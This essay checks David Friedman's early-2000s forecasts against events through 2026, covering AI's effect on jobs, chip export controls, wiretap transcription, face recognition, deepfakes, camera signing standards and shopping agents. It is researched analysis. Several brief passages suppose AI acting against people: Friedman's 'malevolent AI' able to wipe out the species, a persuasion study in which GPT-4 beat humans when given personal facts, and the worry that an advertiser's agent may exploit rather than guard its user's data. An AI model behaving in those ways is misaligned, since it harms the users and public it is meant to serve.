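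Early studies of AI's effect on employment have reached different results. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, ruling out average effects larger than 1 percent.

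The American result fits Friedman's warning about a painful transition, but not the details. Jobs fell rather than pay, and the workers hurt were beginners, not people with valuable skills. Both studies also predate the agents of 2026, which can do much longer tasks. Friedman gave no dates for the shift from labor to capital, and that forecast is not yet due.

### A train without brakes

Friedman argued in his 2018 Cato Unbound essay that a useful technology, even a dangerous one, is likely to happen as long as one country accepts it. He recalled writing years earlier that "this train is not equipped with brakes". The remark is from a passage headed "Brakes? What Brakes?" in the second chapter of the draft.

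His evidence there is surrogate motherhood. Some American states passed laws against surrogacy contracts, but the laws had very little effect because a couple who could afford a surrogate could also afford to make the arrangement in a friendlier state. He then gives AI as a "more disturbing example". Each improvement helps somebody design products, predict stock movements or win wars, and this "almost guarantees that at each stage, someone will take the next step".

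Friedman counted a malevolent AI among "three different technologies that could wipe out the species", in a newspaper interview that the publisher's Cambridge Blog quoted in 2008. But in a remark reproduced by the Cato Institute, he said he was "much more worried about the government making the wrong response". In the draft, he concedes that the case for central control is unusually good for nanotechnology, which might let a talented teenager end the world from his basement. But he also gives smallpox as an example of why he worries about governments. They eliminated the disease, stopped vaccinating and kept too little vaccine, so a terrorist with a sample of the virus could have killed hundreds of millions of people.

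The surrogacy comparison doesn't suit the AI of 2026 very well, because surrogacy needs a clinic and a willing woman, whereas the most advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips that very few companies can make. Governments can restrict the supply of these chips, and the American government has done so. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that since 19 November 2026, American suppliers have needed licenses for advanced chips that go to data centers serving Chinese companies on a significant scale. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to advanced chips in such data centers.

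That would slow a competitor. Its purpose is to keep one country ahead, and that country could still go as fast as it likes. Earlier controls had not left China far behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's best model trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department also used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, 2026). The episode makes Friedman's 2008 claim that "There are no brakes available" look too strong, although his argument allows for it, since he was writing about whole technologies and not single products.

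AI companies might agree to slow down. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI labs accept limits on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to define the limits. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable.

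Friedman's reasoning applies fully to this proposal. Any lab that exceeded a limit while the others waited would gain customers and perhaps military contracts, and so would a lab that never signed. An agreement among American companies alone would not hold the technology back for long, because Chinese models are about three months behind. But so few labs can afford to compete at the frontier that they could plausibly monitor one another, unlike couples looking for a surrogate.

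Friedman's forecast that somebody would take the next step at each stage has been borne out up to December 2026. His claim that no brakes exist is only partly borne out, because governments have delayed models and may slow a whole country's labs. He also assumed that any attempt to prevent a technology would fail. That assumption is not yet due for testing on AI, because no major government has tried to halt its development.

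## Machine listening, face recognition, forged video and software agents

In the 2002 draft, Friedman made forecasts about software that listens, recognizes faces, forges video and bargains for its owner. These forecasts do not depend on human-level AI, so most of them can already be checked against events.

### Computers that listen

Friedman bases his claim that listening is the main cost of a wiretap on an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson, which he gives in a later chapter of *Future Imperfect*. Hanson calculated that the average American wiretap cost more than $50,000 in 1993, or about $32 a conversation, mostly for police officers' time. Software would replace the officers by turning speech into text, searching it for key words and alerting a person when it found any. The dictation programs of 2002 made many mistakes, but Friedman pointed out that a program too inaccurate for dictation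 could still pick out key words.

He then estimated the cost of a system for every phone in America. He assumed that the average American spent half an hour a day on the phone, a figure he said he had made up. That gave about six million conversations at any moment, and he thought the computers to handle them should cost less than a billion dollars. He seems to have counted each call twice, since six million people on the phone make only three million calls, but correcting the mistake strengthens his case. One data center chip can now transcribe more than a hundred calls at once, so three million calls would need at most 30,000 chips, which would cost $900 million even at $30,000 each.

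American prisons have gone furthest with machine listening. The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards* (2025) reports that LeoTech began marketing a tool in 2017 that transcribes prisoners' calls and flags key words, and that at least three states used it during the pandemic to look for mentions of coronavirus. Ohio's 2025 budget set aside $1 million for software to "transcribe and analyze all inmate phone calls". Ohio has about 45,000 prisoners, so that is roughly $22 per prisoner, less than Hanson's figure for one conversation.

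Securus, a large prison phone company, has moved beyond key words by training an AI model on years of prisoners' calls and messages. Its president says the model can spot "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated" (Scripps News' *AI is now screening prison communications to forecast crimes*). Bianca Tylek of the prison rights group Worth Rises objects that Securus pays prisoners nothing for this data and is "actually charging them while collecting their data" (Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*). Securus has been sued in several states for allegedly recording calls between prisoners and their lawyers. It has settled some of the lawsuits and denies recording protected calls on purpose.

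Israel's military transcribes and translates calls gathered through mass surveillance of people who are not in prison. An intelligence officer told Fortune (2025) that he searches the text for terms and patterns, which is the method Friedman described. The OECD's entry *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025) links the system to arrests, blackmail and lethal strikes. The Guardian's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (2025) reports that the same intelligence unit trained a language model on intercepted calls to understand spoken Arabic. Amnesty International notes that Microsoft has since reportedly stopped the unit from using some of its cloud storage.

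American intelligence agencies started much earlier. *The Computers Are Listening* (2015), an article in The Intercept based on documents that Edward Snowden leaked, reports that National Security Agency analysts had what they called "Google for Voice" nearly a decade before the article. That was after Friedman's 2002 draft but before the 2008 book, so he deserves more credit for the draft.

Ordinary police wiretaps, though, have hardly changed. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 of them, compared with 1,773 in the 2005 report. The average cost in 2025 was $92,963, which after inflation is only about a sixth less than Hanson's $50,000. The cost hasn't fallen steadily, either. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder gives averages of $42,216 for 2015 and $119,418 for 2020. One reason the cost hasn't fallen further is that federal law requires officers to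 avoid intercepting irrelevant conversation, so somebody usually has to listen live and switch off when necessary. The reports exclude foreign-intelligence interceptions, as the Administrative Office explains, so they don't cover the agencies most likely to listen in bulk.

Friedman imagined an FBI lawyer arguing that there is no search if only a computer is listening, so the police need a warrant only when a person wants to hear the recording. By then, the computer's report would supply the grounds for the warrant. Police investigating ordinary crimes still need a court order before they start recording.

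Encryption has been a bigger obstacle. Police encountered it in 525 wiretaps in 2025 and could not read the messages in 486 of them. Friedman predicted this in the draft, writing that with strong encryption built into communications, "it won't matter how many telephone lines the FBI can tap". In *A World of Strong Privacy*, Friedman (2008) expected "a level of privacy that human beings have never known before".

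Friedman correctly forecast that computers would do the listening, and cheaply. His suggestion that the government would be able to tap every phone in America was only partly right, because the government could afford to do it but could not understand much of what it collected.

### Faces and Brin's two cities

Friedman took much of his thinking about cameras from the science fiction writer David Brin. *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of Brin's 1998 book, describes two cities ten or twenty years in the future, both with cameras on every lamp post. In one city, only the police can see what the cameras record. In the other, anyone can look through any camera, including those at police headquarters.

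Friedman added face recognition and databases. A computer that recognizes faces turns stored video into a record of "where particular people were when", whereas a policeman on a corner may remember you but can't combine what he saw with what every other policeman saw. Police could also "Point the camera at someone and read off name, age, citizenship, criminal history".

That last forecast has come true almost word for word. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that American immigration agents were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a person's face with government databases and returns a name, a date of birth and immigration details. According to an internal document the site obtained, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for fifteen years, even those of citizens.

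The record of everyone's movements exists in some places. In 2019 a security researcher found an unprotected database, belonging to the Chinese company SenseNets, with details of more than 2.5 million people, many of them in the Xinjiang region, and about 6.7 million records of where they had been in the previous 24 hours. London's police use face recognition more narrowly. In the year to September 2025 they scanned more than three million faces in the street, compared them with a list of wanted people and made 962 arrests, according to the force's annual report. They say they immediately delete the data of anyone who is not on the list. Friedman wrote only that such a record was a "possibility", and he was right about that.

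He also thought that laws against face databases were unlikely and would be hard to enforce, since police departments could ask one another for help. Some places did pass laws, so he was wrong on that point. San Francisco banned police use of face recognition in 2019, and the European Union restricts it. But he correctly predicted the loophole. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighboring forces to run searches for them.

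Elsewhere in the draft, Friedman uses DNA to explain why a match from a huge database is weak evidence. If the chance of a false match is one in a million and the police search seventy million men, about seventy will match by chance. He doesn't apply this argument to faces, but it is even stronger for them because faces are less distinctive than DNA. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after a program matched his driver's license photograph to a blurry still from a shop camera. He was innocent, and the city later paid him $300,000.

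Friedman was less skeptical about crime. *Surveillance Technology* (Friedman, 2008) opens with Brin's claim that cameras in the English town of King's Lynn cut street crime to a seventieth of its former level. Piza and colleagues reviewed forty years of research on surveillance cameras in 2019 and found an average crime reduction of 13 percent, with the best results in car parks. Neither of Brin's nearly crime-free cities has appeared, and the claim Friedman repeated was far too optimistic.

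He doubted that Brin's open city would come about if governments owned the cameras. He thought they would find reasons to restrict access, and the police could leave a few areas "accidentally" uncovered. Even if everyone could watch, he added, "it is the police who have the guns". His doubt about access has been borne out, as no large city lets its residents look through police cameras whenever they like.

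People do watch the police, but with their own phones. In 2020 the Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident. A teenager's video showed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder. Friedman thought private cameras might produce Brin's open society without the government, but he pictured cheap, mosquito-sized flying ones within "a decade or two". Nobody can buy one of those yet, but phones serve much of the same purpose.

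The public can use face recognition on the police too. In 2025 the artist Kyle McDonald put up a website that identifies Los Angeles police officers from photographs. Brin had asked whether people would start wearing masks in public once anyone could search for a face, and that year federal immigration agents did. They could scan a stranger's face while hiding their own. This is much closer to Brin's first city than to his second. In *Privacy and Power*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) had argued that cameras trained on the police foster liberty, while surveillance of everyone fosters control. Americans now have some of both kinds of surveillance, but the government has the databases.

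### The divorce trial

Friedman introduces forged video with an imaginary trial in which his wife sues him for divorce. She shows the court a hidden-camera tape of him making love to six women. His lawyer asks for time to investigate and returns with a tape of her making love to Humphrey Bogart, Napoleon, her own lawyer and the judge. He then gives the judge the address of the video effects firm that made the second tape.

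Friedman wrote that "a reasonable selection of photographs" would be enough to make such a film, and that "in the near future" a competent amateur would be able to do it on a desktop computer. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos that he had made at home by swapping in actresses' faces with free software. Within weeks other people had turned his method into a program that took little skill to use. By 2024 Microsoft researchers could turn a single photograph and a sound recording into a convincing video of a person talking.

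The forecast came true. Fifteen years is a generous reading of "near future", but Friedman gave no date, and in 2002 making a convincing fake of a real person still required a film studio. He expected the fakes to come from better animation and didn't foresee programs that learn a face from examples.

He was also right about the subject matter. Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, found in *The State of Deepfakes* (2019) that 96 percent of the deepfake videos it had counted online were pornographic. But Friedman treated forgery as a problem of evidence, harmful because people believe the film. A woman whose classmates pass around a fake nude picture of her suffers even if they all know it is fake, so better authentication would not help her. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which make such pictures, and AI-generated child sexual abuse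 material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

In Friedman's story, the lawyer challenges the wife's tape by showing how easily somebody could have faked it, without proving that it is false. Tesla's lawyers tried a similar tactic in a real court in Santa Clara County in 2023, when they argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. The judge was not persuaded, because the same argument would let famous people disown anything they had said in public.

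In September 2025 a judge in Alameda County, California, threw out a housing case because the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. In the video, the witness appeared to speak in a monotone and kept repeating the same expressions. The judge caught this fake by eye but might well miss a better one.

Friedman thought video would remain usable in trials if a good enough trail of evidence showed where and when it was filmed. So far he has been right, as American courts still mostly use their ordinary rules for authenticating evidence. In 2025 the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence was holding a special rule on deepfakes in reserve. Under its draft, whoever alleges a forgery must first offer enough evidence for a court to find one. The other side must then show that the item is more likely than not genuine. Friedman's fictional lawyer would fail at the first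 step, because a film of Napoleon is no evidence that the other tape was forged.

### Cameras that sign their footage

Friedman's technical remedy was a camera that signs what it records. The camera calculates a short digest of the footage and encrypts that digest with a secret key stored inside the camera. Altering even a single frame would produce a different digest. Anyone with the corresponding public key can decrypt the original digest and compare it with a new one made from the footage. If the two match, that camera recorded the footage and nobody has changed it since.

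Friedman immediately saw the flaw in cameras that sign their recordings. The owner can point the camera at a screen showing a forgery, and the camera will sign its accurate recording of that screen.

Leica, Sony and Nikon now sell cameras that sign pictures under C2PA, a standard developed by a group of technology and media companies. Some Sony cameras also address Friedman's flaw by recording depth as well as color, so that a checker can tell a real scene from a flat screen. In September 2025 a photographer used a Nikon camera's double-exposure function to make it sign a picture it had not taken, of a pug flying an airplane. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates.

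Events have borne out both the remedy and Friedman's warning that owners would find ways to subvert it. The larger problem has been getting anyone to check the signatures. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video carrying C2PA data to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description. A missing signature also doesn't prove much, because most cameras still don't add one.

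### Computerized con men

In the chapter on virtual reality, Friedman observes that most of us, con men aside, are poor liars because our faces and voices give us away. He writes, "Even if I have no talent for lying, my computer may." He argues that once somebody works out how expressions and posture convey honesty, software could correct a speaker's image during a call.

Apple and Nvidia already offer a mild version, software that adjusts a caller's eyes so that he seems to be looking at you when he is looking at his screen.

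Serious fraud has relied on imitating people the victim already trusts, which is simpler than making a stranger look honest. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. He suspected a scam until he joined a video call with the officer and several colleagues, who all looked and sounded right but were fake. He made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million. According to the Hong Kong police, the criminals had prepared the video in advance from public recordings, and the call included little real conversation.

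Friedman's idea also depends on people being good at spotting liars, which they are not. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined experiments with more than 24,000 participants and found that people told lies from truth 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Software that hides the signs of lying therefore can't make liars much harder to catch.

Machines can also persuade through text alone. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate a set topic online, some against another person and some against the AI model GPT-4. Some opponents of each kind received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in 64 percent of the comparisons where the two differed. Without them, it did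 about as well as people did, and having the facts didn't make human opponents more persuasive. The debates were short and on topics like school uniforms, so we can't infer from them how many people an AI could persuade to hand over their savings.

The forecast has partly come true. Computers can help a bad liar deceive people on a video call, but mostly by changing who he appears to be, which hasn't required anyone to work out which facial expressions signal honesty.

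### Browsers that bargain

Friedman's forecast about software agents starts from the question of why few sellers let customers pay more for privacy. A magazine could charge a lower subscription price to readers who let it resell their names and a higher price to those who don't. But the information is worth only a few cents, and reading the terms takes time worth more than that. A browser programmed with the value you place on privacy could instead negotiate with a program on the website, at little cost. If the two programs couldn't agree, you would never see the page.

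He thought this was becoming possible through P3P, the Platform for Privacy Preferences. A website would describe its privacy policy in a standard code, and the browser would compare it with the user's preferences and warn of any conflict. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, adopted P3P on 16 April 2002, three days after the date on Friedman's draft. Early versions had included negotiation, but the consortium removed it before adopting the standard.

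P3P failed anyway. Microsoft's Internet Explorer used a short form of the code to decide which cookies to accept, which gave websites a reason to send whatever code would get their cookies accepted. In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon and colleagues checked 33,139 websites that used the short form and found errors in 11,176. Google's code was a sentence saying that it was not a P3P policy, yet Internet Explorer accepted Google's cookies. Friedman had presumed that websites would be liable for misstating their policies, but few faced much legal risk. Microsoft abandoned P3P with Windows 10, and the consortium declared it obsolete in 2018.

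Its nearest successor is Global Privacy Control, a signal that tells every website not to sell the user's data. California requires businesses to obey it, and from January 2027 browsers will have to offer such a signal there. It saves people the trouble of reading policies, as Friedman wanted, but it relies on a legal right and doesn't let them trade their data for a discount.

The personal agents of 2026 can do far more than P3P required. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, in about six weeks (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). An agent built on a language model can also read a privacy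 policy in plain English, so websites no longer need a special code.

Even so, these agents don't do the job Friedman had in mind. They shop and write letters, but most websites still offer one set of terms and give an agent nobody to bargain with. Some companies don't want agents on their sites at all. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site.

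The agents also need to see a lot of private information to be useful. Friedman wrote that the only way of protecting information that works is "not to let the information out in the first place", and connecting an email account to Muse lets it out. The browser he described worked for its user against the website, whereas Muse belongs to a company that makes nearly all its money from advertising and so has an interest in the data that a good privacy agent would withhold.

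P3P was the wrong technology to pick. The broader forecast, that software would bargain over privacy for its users, is not yet due. The software is probably good enough now, but someone would have to sell an agent that earns them more by keeping its user's secrets than by using them.
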